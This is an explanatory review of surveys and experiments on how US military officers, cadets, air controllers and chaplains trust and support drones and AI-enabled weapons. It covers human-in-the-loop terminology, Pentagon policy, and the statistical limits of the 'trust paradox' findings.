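# Surveys of US military officers and cadets on AI-enabled weapons and decision aids

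## Who is surveyed, and what they are asked about

Since 2023 a handful of researchers have surveyed US military officers and cadets about weapons and software that use artificial intelligence (AI). They want to know whether the people who must use these systems in a war will trust them, and on what terms. An army may gain little from software that finds targets faster than analysts can if its officers second-guess every output, but officers who accept every output will eventually fire at the wrong target. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) discusses both problems. Lushenko, an Army War College researcher who has run several of these surveys, adds that scholars had yet to study systematically what makes servicemembers trust AI.

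Lushenko surveyed officers in October 2023, and an experiment at West Point dates from May 2025. Both came before the 2026 war against Iran, in which US forces reportedly used AI heavily in targeting. They also came before the Pentagon announced in a January 2026 memo that it would become an "AI-first" fighting force. It has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which also describes the memo. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare under a four-star officer, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

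### The schools and their students

American officers go back to school several times in a career. Many start as cadets, either at a service academy (West Point for the Army, Annapolis for the Navy and Marine Corps, Colorado Springs for the Air and Space Forces) or in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC), which runs alongside a degree at a civilian university. After four years, West Point cadets graduate as second lieutenants, the lowest officer rank. ROTC commissions more Army officers each year than West Point does, so a study of West Point cadets may not represent young officers in general.

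About ten years later, officers attend a staff college, such as the Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, where majors learn to plan operations for large units. At the next level, the Army War College in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, teaches strategy, mostly to lieutenant colonels and colonels with about two decades of service. The Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, runs both a staff-level and a senior course, so a "war college student" there may be a major or a lieutenant commander. Most future generals and admirals are graduates of these schools.

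Researchers want to survey war-college officers because, Lushenko argues, they turn battlefield actions into campaign plans and strategy, and have influence over policy. These officers are hard to reach, since no polling firm keeps a panel of colonels, but Lushenko has easier access because he works at a war college.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) use cadets as a proxy for officers in *What is Human in Judgment?*, their report of the West Point experiment. They give three reasons: the Army picks its leaders overwhelmingly from West Point graduates, cadets there receive training in AI, and all of them go through basic military training. The first reason is a prediction about the cadets' future careers. They may well become commanders, but they do not yet have the experience of being held accountable for a bad strike.

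Neither group represents the whole force, because the samples leave out enlisted personnel, who make up roughly four fifths of it and operate much of its equipment. This omission matters more for AI than it would for nuclear weapons, for example. *Trusting AI*, an Army War College monograph by Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023), argues that a few specialists could manage nuclear weapons, whereas almost everyone in uniform will need some understanding of AI and data.

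### Convenience samples and random assignment

Statisticians call a group like this a convenience sample because the researcher questions whoever is within reach instead of drawing names at random from the whole population. At West Point, the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 236 of the cadets (44.6%) finished the survey. Kahn and colleagues call the result a representative cross-section of the academy because every cadet has to take the course. The requirement avoids the risk of hearing only from cadets who chose to study politics. But more than half of those invited did not finish, and the cadets who did may be keener on the subject or on bonus points. Even a random sample of 236 people has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way on a yes-or-no question, and with 100 people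 the margin is about 10.

Random assignment can help identify what caused a difference in answers, even in a convenience sample. Suppose 200 officers take a survey, and a computer randomly assigns each one to read about either a drone that a person controls or a drone that picks its own targets. Age, rank, combat experience and temperament will be spread more or less evenly across the two groups, so if the first group reports more trust, the description is the likely cause. That inference applies to these 200 officers. Whether sergeants, or colonels five years from now, would react the same way is a guess, although similar results from another school or country make it a better one. Random assignment doesn't help with comparisons between kinds of people, such as cadets and civilians or colonels and lieutenants, because a survey can't randomly assign people to those groups. A gap between them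 could come from training, from age, or from the sort of person who joins the Army.

### In, on and off the loop

Many of the survey questions are about how much a person still has to do. The usual shorthand is that the human is in, on or off "the loop", meaning the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing.

Suppose a drone films a truck parked under trees, and software classifies the truck as a missile launcher. With a human **in the loop**, the system fires only after an officer has looked at the film and approved the shot. With a human **on the loop**, the system fires by itself unless the officer watching it presses a button to stop it. With the human **off the loop**, the officer switched the system on at dawn, set to destroy launchers in a certain valley, the truck drove in at noon, and the officer finds out about the strike afterwards. The step from the first arrangement to the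 second is large because a minute's distraction no longer delays the strike but lets it go ahead, even if the software has mistaken a farmer's truck for a launcher.

Not all authors use the words this way. Lushenko uses "on the loop" for people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations, and his example is semi-autonomous drones. US policy uses "operator-supervised" for a weapon that can attack by itself but that an operator can halt, which is close to the second version of the strike. An officer who reads a recommendation and then decides could be "on the loop" in Lushenko's sense and "in the loop" in most other people's. So when a survey finds that officers prefer a human "on the loop", we can tell what they preferred only from the wording they read.

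The human's role is also changing in official doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, reports that the Pentagon approved a revision of US targeting doctrine in April without publishing it. The revised text anticipates a shift from humans initiating actions, as they do now, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the revised text is about future systems and the official was describing current practice.

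### Weapons that select and software that advises

In two versions of the truck strike, the machine chooses what to hit. Much military AI is less autonomous. A decision aid recommends or ranks options, for example by flagging one truck as a probable launcher and another as less urgent, and a person decides.

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sensors and uses image recognition to help staff identify targets. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research on the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where a team of twenty using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 Iraq war. They also write that US Central Command reportedly used Maven in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes, a job that once took hours or days. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a formal program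 of record, which gives it a lasting place in the department's plans, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

Whether an AI system only advises on targets or in practice selects them depends on how much time and attention the person approving its recommendations has. An officer who approves forty recommendations an hour formally makes forty decisions, but has an average of 90 seconds for each. The same officer may therefore answer a question about "AI-enabled weapons" differently from one about "AI that recommends targets," even if both systems would destroy the same target.

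### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on the matter. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and reissued it on 25 January 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave the people who command and operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It defines three kinds of weapon:

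| The directive's term | What the weapon does | Nearest loop position |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected | In |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Selects and engages targets itself; an operator can intervene and stop it | On |
| Autonomous | Once activated, selects and engages targets with no further intervention by an operator | Off |

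Strictly, operator-supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons. The last column is a brief explanation that fits some cases only loosely. For example, a homing missile that locks on after launch can count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew fired it so that only the intended targets were likely to be in its view.

Senior officials must approve weapons that select their own targets twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon will operate within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, that realistic testing supports it (planned by the first review and completed by the second), and that lawyers have examined it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, as long as they target equipment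 and not people. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it bans nothing outright. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for it in 2023 and later co-wrote the West Point study, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. An officer who says in a survey that a person should approve every strike is asking for more than US policy requires.

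The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, including software that only advises. CSIS argues that the definition should cover software that picks targets and directs other machines to strike them, because such software already does what the directive means by "select and engage". International forums have also not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs members of Congress.

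The 2023 text of the directive is probably still in force. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June (until 3 September) to update it, and ordered yearly reviews after that. A search of news coverage up to 2 December 2026 found no revised text, though the Pentagon may have issued one with little publicity.

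Some projects may not follow the softer guidance around the directive. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten military AI projects for a report in October 2026. According to KJZZ, officials on four of them said the project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. These were only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, officers have some reason to wonder how well others have checked a system before it reaches them.

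### Trust, support and reliance

Trust, support and reliance are easy to confuse. Trust, in these studies, is the belief that a system will reliably perform as expected, usually rated on a scale from 1 to 5. Support is approval of the system's adoption or use. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what a person does with the system's output.

An officer's trust in an AI system, support for adopting it, and reliance on it can differ. Suppose a major's unit may get a program that marks vehicles on drone footage as hostile or civilian. She rates her trust in it 2 out of 5 because she thinks it makes too many mistakes, but she wants the Army to buy it because the enemy has one. Researchers found this combination of more support than trust in experiments at the war colleges, and they call it a trust paradox. A colleague who has seen the test results rates his trust 5, but opposes buying the program because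 he thinks no machine should have a part in choosing whom to kill. After the Army buys it, the major has more vehicles on her screen one night than she can check. She relies on the program completely, accepting every marking, though she trusts it no more than before. Her colleague overrules it the first time it contradicts what he sees, even though he trusts it.

Something like that last case happened in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger jet. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Researchers call such unwarranted rejection algorithm aversion, and they call the opposite error, relying too much on a machine's advice, automation bias. A questionnaire can measure trust and support, but to measure reliance, researchers have to give people advice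 and watch what they do with it, which was the purpose of the West Point experiment.

Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform reliably, which combines a belief with an act. He chose this definition because it is measurable and resembles the Pentagon's own. But officers filling in a questionnaire are not deciding whether to use a technology, so their answers are better evidence of the belief than of the act. Lushenko concedes that apparent trust may be over-reliance, and that some of it may be performance, because leaders set the culture in which subordinates adopt new tools. A war-college student who knows that the Pentagon wants AI adopted quickly might report more trust than they have, and researchers could not detect this from the rating alone.

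## Drone surveys and trust questionnaires

The surveys on AI grew out of earlier research on remotely piloted drones. Lushenko wrote about his AI experiment for a military readership in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. He began his discussion of trust there with a 2017 finding that American troops under fire would rather have a pilot overhead than a drone, though he noted that others had contested it.

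Lushenko notes that most studies of attitudes to drones poll the public, and he cites only two studies of soldiers. One is the source of the 2017 finding. The other, Lin-Greenberg's 2022 study, examined escalation rather than trust, using wargames backed by a survey experiment to study how drones affect a crisis between states. On AI, Lushenko also cites Miron and colleagues (2025), who studied senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College and found that they weighed largely the same factors he had tested on Americans.

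### The people who call in air strikes

In 2014 and early 2015, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider questioned people who direct close air support, which means air attacks on targets near friendly troops. They questioned joint terminal attack controllers, who can clear an aircraft to attack, and joint fires observers, who supply targeting information but cannot give that clearance. Both work on the ground near the fighting, so a badly aimed bomb could hit them.

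The sample was large for a military survey. Schneider and Macdonald (2016) reported about 500 surveys and interviews in *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*, while Macdonald and Schneider (2018) gave a figure of about 450 in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*. Respondents came from the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, and the researchers chose them by job rather than rank. They recruited at bases across the country and through veterans' groups, social media sites for controllers and the special operations community. This was a snowball sample, in which early respondents lead the researcher to later ones, and therefore a convenience sample like those at the war colleges.

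Each respondent chose between a crewed aircraft and an armed drone in a series of scenarios, which varied the danger to the aircrew, to troops on the ground, to the mission and to civilians. The researchers published the main results in *Foreign Affairs* in 2017 and the full study, *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies*, in 2019. *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*, by Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), quotes the finding that almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, by Askonas and Howard (2018), reports that 63% still preferred one when the danger was high for both the aircrew and the ground troops.

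Respondents named an aircraft more than 100 times in the survey's space for explanations, although nobody had asked them to. Of these write-ins, 48% were for the A-10, a slow attack plane with a large gun, designed for close air support. Another 13% were for the AC-130 gunship, and only 9% were for the F-16, a fast fighter that does many jobs. In interviews, one controller told Schneider and Macdonald that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform." Controllers said they wanted a "warm fuzzy", meaning the reassurance of a pilot who shares some of the danger and whose main job is to support troops.

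If many respondents pictured an A-10 when they read "manned aircraft", part of the gap may reflect a preference for that plane over the drones of 2014. In interviews, the researchers tried to separate the effect of the plane from that of the pilot's location by asking controllers whether they would rather have ten remotely piloted A-10s or one with a pilot on board, and controllers chose the one with a pilot on board. That suggests the pilot's location mattered, though Askonas and Howard think affection for a famous airplane influenced the answer. They suggest that a cavalryman in 1913 might have chosen one horse over ten horseless carriages.

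Macdonald and Schneider also use the word "trust" differently from the AI surveys. They call the belief that a drone can complete a mission "confidence" and reserve "trust" for the willingness to use it. Trust ratings in the AI surveys mostly measure what Macdonald and Schneider call confidence. Their claim that troops don't trust drones is therefore closer to a claim about support, and it isn't directly comparable to a trust score from a war college.

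### Whether experience changes the preference

Macdonald and Schneider found no clear evidence that controllers disliked drones because they were unfamiliar with them. Neither serving in Iraq or Afghanistan nor directing an armed drone in combat made a statistically significant difference to their preference. Respondents had done an average of 20% of their controls with drones. Those above that average were slightly more favorable to drones, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.308).

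Personal contact looked a little more promising. Controllers had met the crew face to face before 12% of their controls with crewed aircraft and 6% of those with drones. They had talked with the crew by phone before 30% and 13%, respectively. Among respondents with above-average contact with drone crews, the shares who preferred drones or had no preference doubled, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The researchers took these results as a hint that training and contact could help. That is reasonable, but nobody assigned controllers at random to work with drones, so even a significant difference might have reflected their units or missions.

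### The drone crews object

The *Foreign Affairs* article annoyed many people who worked with drones. Colby Howard had directed both drones and crewed aircraft as a controller with Marine reconnaissance in Iraq. He and Askonas argued that most controllers outside special operations had hardly ever worked with an armed drone, so the survey had recorded stereotypes. They also pointed out that a drone crew can ignore danger to its aircraft, and that drones had caused one documented friendly-fire incident involving US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, compared with dozens for crewed aircraft. They conceded that the comparison is inexact because there were more crewed aircraft.

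Anderson and colleagues, a group of nine that included senior Predator and Reaper pilots, went further. They wrote that half of the Marines' controllers are themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft and have an obvious reason to prefer them. They argued that the sample shouldn't have included fires observers, and that a snowball sample may measure the opinions of a few groups of friends. The survey's researchers also hadn't asked who belonged to special operations, where experience with drones was concentrated. Anderson and colleagues also cited controllers' conduct in the battle for Sirte, in Libya, where more than 70% of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk, and some landed within 25 meters.

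These are good reasons not to treat 90% as the figure for all controllers, still less for controllers today. But they don't show that the respondents misreported their own preferences, and Macdonald and Schneider had said that they were studying perceptions, not whether the perceptions were correct. The strike records are limited evidence of preference, because a controller in Sirte could use only the aircraft available and might accept a Reaper while wishing for an A-10. According to Anderson and colleagues, drones flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the region but carried out only 7% of its strikes in 2015 and 9% in 2016, though they helped find or track the target in about 81% of all strikes. The records are stronger evidence against the claim that troops were unwilling to use drones, which is how the researchers had defined a lack of trust.

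Both sides expected attitudes to change. Macdonald and Schneider called their results a snapshot, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, replied in *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) that troops would learn to trust drones. The center agreed that drones at the time had limits, but rejected the suggestion that policymakers should reconsider an uncrewed future.

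### Army chaplains on drone strikes

Army chaplains advise commanders on the morality of using force, so they have to consider the people a drone may kill, whereas controllers judge it by whether it will protect them. Lushenko helped to survey chaplains in February 2024, and *Chaplains and the Legitimacy of Drone Warfare* reports answers from 283 of them in the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve. Lushenko said in *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a podcast with the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, that every Army chaplain had the chance to take part. The paper describes the sample as representative, but the respondents were self-selected, as they were in the West Point survey.

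In this scenario experiment, a control group of chaplains read only that the US military had used drones against terrorists abroad. Four other groups read about strikes that differed in targeting standard and location. The standard was either near certainty, which the text linked to no civilian casualties, or the looser standard of reasonable certainty, which it linked to some. The location was either a declared theater of war, such as Afghanistan, or an undeclared one, such as Pakistan. The chaplains then rated the morality and legality of the strikes, and their own support for them, from 1 to 5.

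| Strike described | Moral rating against control group | Legal rating against control group |
|---|---|---|
| Declared theater, near certainty | +7.3% | +7.2% |
| Declared theater, reasonable certainty | −5.9% | −1.8% |
| Undeclared theater, near certainty | −7.8% | about −20% |
| Undeclared theater, reasonable certainty | −18.2% | about −20% |

For morality, only the first and last rows differ from the control group by more than chance would easily explain. For legality, every row except the second does. Location mattered most for the legality ratings, which were roughly 0.7 points lower on the five-point scale for strikes in an undeclared theater, however strict the targeting standard, and better protection of civilians did not make up for that drop.

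Because a computer assigned the descriptions, the differences come from what the chaplains read. But in the description of a "declared" theater, the United Nations had sanctioned the conflict and US troops were on the ground, while in an undeclared theater neither was true. The experiment can't show which of these facts affected the ratings, and a chaplain may care a great deal about only one of them. The groups were also small, averaging fewer than 60 people.

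Chaplains' support for strikes was noticeably lower than their legitimacy ratings, even for the strikes they rated most legitimate. Lushenko calls this a legitimacy paradox in the podcast. In the trust paradox, support is higher than trust, so support isn't consistently above or below other attitudes. Chaplains with combat experience also tended to give lower legal ratings, although the evidence is weak (p < 0.10) and Macdonald and Schneider found no link between war service and controllers' preferences.

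### From a distant pilot to no pilot

These respondents were judging drones flown by people, not AI. A Reaper has a crew, and a controller talks to that crew by radio, much as they would to the pilot of an F-16. Anderson and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as one between two humans, with a machine in between. They quote Jim Mattis, then Defense Secretary, who said that someone is flying the drone, whereas "A.I. is fundamentally different." They also caution against generalizing to all uncrewed aircraft, because every armed drone in the survey was a Predator or one of its descendants.

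How far the controllers' attitudes toward drones carry over to AI depends on their cause, which the survey did not establish. If the controllers wanted a pilot who shared the danger, they would presumably trust an autonomous aircraft even less than a Reaper, since no pilot shares the danger or even listens on the radio. If the drones were merely unfamiliar, distrust of AI should also fade once troops have seen it work. If the problem was poor radios or the wrong bombs, their attitudes are weak evidence about AI either way.

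Lushenko believes that AI magnifies people's existing worries about drones, especially about telling combatants from civilians and about who is responsible when a strike goes wrong. This is plausible, but the chaplain survey couldn't test it because it had no AI condition. The drone research is more useful as a source of factors to test. For his war-college experiment in October 2023, a few months before the chaplain survey, Lushenko drew on earlier drone studies to choose features of AI that might raise or lower trust, including the danger to civilians and soldiers and the degree of outside oversight.

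### A questionnaire for armed robots

The Army has tried to build a questionnaire for autonomous weapons from scratch. In 2023 the Pentagon set up a center to study calibrated trust, or trust that matches how well a system performs. Researchers at the Army's Armaments Center in New Jersey took on the work on weapons, which Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*.

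Psychologists had several tested scales for trust in automation, but the Army researchers thought them too general for weapons. Developers had tested the scales mostly on civilians, or on young service members with little experience of soldiering, and the questions did not cover the stress of battle or the consequences of a lethal machine's mistakes. A person who finds a warehouse robot dependable may still not know whether they would trust an armed one.

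To write better questions, the researchers consulted a major and a sergeant first class, whom they reached through a West Point cadet on an internship. The resulting questions ask soldiers to compare the AI with a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier each relies on in combat, and to judge whether it would stay concealed, avoid shooting its own side, give proper covering fire, watch the flank, and carry out an order to kill without constant supervision. Some questions use a scale from 1 to 5, some are true or false, and others allow a short written answer.

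Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. The events ranged from a tabletop wargame with 13 participants to live-fire trials of a drone that drops munitions and a four-legged robot with a gun. The soldiers are more like the people who would fight beside such weapons than war-college students are, and unlike most survey respondents, many had just used the system they were rating.

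The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the answers from three of the events, with 67 participants in total. Factor analysis identifies groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, on the assumption that each group reflects one underlying attitude. The analysis produced four groups. One concerned whether the device works and follows the mission plan, another whether it is negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it contained favorable questions about trust that counted negatively.

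Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not be a clear measure of trust. They partly blame confusing questions and questions that ask two things at once. (An invented example would be "the robot shoots accurately and is safe to stand near", where a soldier may agree with only one half.) Sixty-seven people is also a small sample for sorting questions into groups. The result should worry researchers who measure trust with a single rating from 1 to 5, because that rating may mix together several things respondents have in mind. A questionnaire with many items can reveal this, but researchers can't see it in a single rating.

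The paper gives no trust scores, so it doesn't show whether infantry soldiers trust armed robots. A sound questionnaire could measure how many soldiers trust a given robot, and written answers could give their reasons, including some that no researcher had thought of. But it couldn't identify which feature of the robot led soldiers to trust it. For example, if soldiers rated the drone above the four-legged robot, the cause could be its speed, noise, weapon or how often it breaks down, since the two robots differ in all of these. People are often wrong about which of these has swayed them.

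The Army team tried to isolate one such feature at the live-fire trial by dividing 18 soldiers into three groups that used the same drone with different rates of success. With about six soldiers in each group, only a very large difference in trust could be distinguished from chance. The trial ended when all three drones had broken.

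## Scenario experiments at the war colleges: support without trust

In a scenario experiment, researchers can isolate one feature of a weapon, as the Army team tried to do at its live-fire trial, by changing a sentence in the weapon's description rather than modifying a drone. The method also works for weapons that have not been built. Its weakness is that officers rate only a few lines of text, so two officers may picture very different machines.

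In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) reported a survey experiment he ran in October 2023 with officers at the Army War College and the Naval War College. He randomly assigned each officer to one of five groups. Four groups read about an AI technology used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read a scenario that did not vary these features. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it, each from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

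The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine, published the article in 2023 and advertised it to subscribers as "troubling evidence from the US military." No peer-reviewed version seems to have followed. In the article, Lushenko does not report how many officers took part or include the scenarios or questions. The nearly 100 high-quality responses he described in a piece for the Modern War Institute came from a separate conjoint experiment, which he ran at the same two colleges in the same month.

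Most respondents were between major and colonel, or the naval equivalents, and many had deployed to combat and made decisions about drones. Lushenko calls them a hard test because experienced officers may be more inclined to distrust AI than junior officers who grew up with computers. That would make a finding of trust more convincing, but these officers mostly distrusted AI, as one would expect if they were already inclined to.

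### Four types of warfare

Crossing the level of decision with the type of oversight gives four types of warfare. The examples below expand on Lushenko's.

| Type | Decisions | Oversight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Tactical | Human | Software locates an enemy arms cache, and an officer decides whether to destroy it |
| Minotaur | Tactical | Machine | An algorithm directs a foot patrol or a formation of fighter jets |
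| Mosaic | Strategic | Human | Software forecasts the enemy's moves and plans supplies, and commanders settle the strategy |
| Singleton | Strategic | Machine | An "AI general" sets the course of the war |

The names come from several writers, not all of whom use them as Lushenko does. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, introduced the centaur, with a human head on a horse's body, as an image of people and machines combining their strengths. He compared this to chess, where a person and a computer together can play better than either alone. The idea is not limited to tactics, and Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* applies it to strategic planning. In *The Singleton Paradox*, Zweibelson (2023) used "singleton" for a future artificial intelligence that might disrupt war itself.

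The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke argued in 2023 that the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body, was a better picture of future armies than the centaur. In the podcast by Lushenko and colleagues, Henschke said that the AI would make the decisions while humans did "the dirty work out in the field." Sparrow imagined asking a soldier at a checkpoint what he was doing there and hearing that a computer had told him to stand there. Henschke expected machines to take over strategic decisions more than the choice of whether to kill, whereas Lushenko defines the minotaur as tactical.

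Officers could also have understood "machine oversight" in two ways. Lushenko describes systems with little human oversight as "killer robots", which choose targets with the human off the loop. He also defines minotaur warfare as machine control of humans in combat. A colonel might welcome a swarm of drones that picks its own targets, since it keeps soldiers out of danger, but object strongly to software that gives his soldiers orders. Without the wording of the scenario, it is hard to know which meaning the officers had in mind when they rated it.

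### How the ratings compared with the baseline

Lushenko's text gives figures for only four of the eight comparisons with the baseline group. The other four, including both for centaur warfare, appear only in charts, as do the mean ratings.

| Type | Trust against baseline | Support against baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | −18.8% | −18.3% |
| Mosaic | −10.5% | No figure in the text |
| Minotaur | No figure in the text | About 6.5%, probably a rise |
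| Centaur | No figure in the text | No figure in the text |

Lushenko writes that officers supported minotaur warfare more than the other types, "with change in the level of support around 6.5 percent", but he does not say whether support rose or fell. A rise is the more natural reading, because he has just described a fall for singleton warfare and begins the contrast with "however". But his wording would also fit a smaller fall than for the other types.

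Officers' trust and support both fell by nearly a fifth when the scenario put a machine in charge of strategy. This was the clearest result, and both drops were statistically significant. If the baseline group's average was near the middle of the five-point scale, trust probably fell by a little over half a point, which would move a typical officer some way from neutral toward distrust.

Lushenko also says that officers consistently prefer human control and "demonstrate more trust for mosaic warfare." The claim about trust holds only in comparison with singleton warfare. Trust in mosaic warfare was 10.5% lower than in the baseline, an AI technology whose role the scenario left open. This drop is less certain than the one for singleton warfare. The difference between the mosaic and baseline averages was significant, but when Lushenko estimated the average change in the probability of trust,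 only the singleton result was significant.

The gap of about 8 percentage points between the two strategic scenarios suggests that human oversight helped. But Lushenko reports only tests of each scenario against the baseline, and one result can easily be significant and the other borderline even when the true difference between the scenarios is small. Mosaic warfare's rank also depends on the missing trust figures for the tactical scenarios. If trust fell by less than 10.5% in both, mosaic warfare was the second least trusted of the four types.

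The support ratings contradict the idea that officers consistently prefer human control. Minotaur warfare, with a machine in control, got more support than centaur warfare, with a human in control. Lushenko notes that officers were more supportive of tactical AI under machine supervision, and he thinks their answers fit Kenneth Payne's prediction that "warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists." A preference for human control of strategy would fit these figures better than a preference for human control in general.

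All of these comparisons are hard to interpret because officers in the baseline group had to imagine for themselves what the technology decided and who supervised it. If most of them pictured something like a Reaper, whose crew makes the targeting decisions, the baseline already included human oversight, and a scenario that specified it would have added little. If they pictured killer robots, their support was probably lower, and the other scenarios could more easily exceed it.

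### The public survey behind the trust paradox

Lushenko took the idea of a trust paradox from a survey of the American public that he had helped run. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023) cites social media as a precedent for supporting something one distrusts, since people use social media heavily while worrying about privacy and misinformation.

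In October 2022 the researchers questioned 1,008 Americans, whom a survey company had recruited to match the population by age, gender, race and location. Each respondent read several descriptions of AI applications that varied at random in field of use (armed drones, police surveillance, cars, surgery or social media moderation), degree of autonomy, precision, and who regulated them. After each description, respondents said on a five-point scale how far they agreed that they supported the use of AI in that setting, and how far they trusted it.

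Average support was higher than average trust in every field and at every level of autonomy. On a 0-to-1 scale, the gap was 0.059 for police surveillance, 0.054 for armed drones, 0.050 for cars, 0.047 for surgery and 0.045 for social media. With 5,040 sets of ratings, gaps of this size would very rarely appear by chance (p < 0.001). On the original five-point scale, the gaps are about a fifth of a point.

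"Paradox" is a strong word for a gap of a fifth of a point between support and trust. In one case in the researchers' statistical model, a car under manual control with 85% precision and regulation by its users, support scored 3.27 and trust 3.10, both slightly above the midpoint of 3. The averages also don't show how many individuals supported a technology they distrusted. An average gap of 0.2 could arise if one respondent in five rated trust 3 and support 4 while everyone else rated the two equally, and in that case nobody would have supported a technology they distrusted.

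### Finding the paradox among officers

Among officers, the evidence for a paradox comes mainly from the minotaur scenario. Lushenko found that officers who read it rated their support higher than their trust, a statistically significant difference. He concluded that officers can approve of adopting AI that they do not trust. In the singleton scenario, by contrast, support and trust fell from baseline by almost the same amount.

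The result would mean more if we knew the gap in the baseline group. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the minotaur group averaged 3.4 for support and 3.0 for trust, while the baseline group averaged 3.3 and 2.9. Both groups would have a gap of 0.4, so the minotaur scenario would not have caused it. If the baseline group had instead averaged 3.0 on both, the scenario would have caused the whole gap. A researcher can distinguish these cases by testing whether the two groups' gaps differ. Lushenko says that the minotaur scenario shifted support more than trust, which points toward the second case, but he does not report this test.

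### Two scales and several tests

Support and trust ratings both run from 1 to 5, but they measure different things, so rating one higher than the other isn't a contradiction. People may also find it easier to agree that they support something than that they trust it, perhaps because "trust" sounds like more of a commitment. That tendency would produce a gap for almost any technology, not just AI.

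The public survey gives some reason to suspect this. Kreps and colleagues found a gap of 0.052 in the "manual" condition, which had no machine autonomy, and 0.049 with full autonomy. If people felt torn about handing decisions to machines, the gap should have grown with the level of autonomy, but it hardly changed. This isn't conclusive, because the survey introduced even the manual systems as AI-enabled technologies, and some respondents may have reacted to the label. A question about something without AI, such as a new rifle or a human surgeon, would have been a better check.

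A second experiment on the same respondents shows that the choice of comparison can also matter. The researchers asked some people about armed drones, cars or social media moderation, and others only about advances in AI in general. People who read about drones gave lower ratings on both scales than this general group, and the difference was larger for support than for trust. In the first experiment, support for drones had been higher than trust. Both results can be true because the first experiment compares support directly with trust, while the second compares each with its level in a control group. A chart of changes from baseline, like one in Lushenko's article, therefore can't establish a trust paradox without the ratings themselves.

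Lushenko found the officers' gap mostly in one scenario. If the wording of the questions alone had caused it, the gap should have been about the same size in every scenario, as it was in the public survey. The difference between scenarios, if real, is therefore evidence that wording was not the only cause.

The gap between support and trust in the minotaur scenario may be a false positive. If officers had no true gap in any of the four scenarios, testing each at the usual 5% threshold would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Comparing both trust and support against baseline brings the total to a dozen tests, which adds more chances for a false positive. Lushenko's article mentions no correction for multiple tests and no preregistered prediction that the minotaur scenario would stand out. The earlier public survey made some gap likely, but gave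 no reason to expect one in that scenario in particular.

Knowing the number of officers would help readers judge how reliable the results are. If the baseline group's average trust was 3, the 10.5% drop for mosaic warfare was about 0.3 points. If officers' ratings also varied about as much as the public's, each group would need roughly 100 officers, or about 500 in all, for that drop to reach the 5% significance threshold. A smaller sample could be enough if officers' ratings varied less than the public's, or if Lushenko used a looser threshold.

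The paradox may still be real. Two studies with very different respondents found a gap between support and trust, and such a gap is plausible. But the experiment is better evidence that officers dislike AI in charge of strategy than that they are especially willing to support tactical AI they distrust.

### Why officers might back a system they distrust

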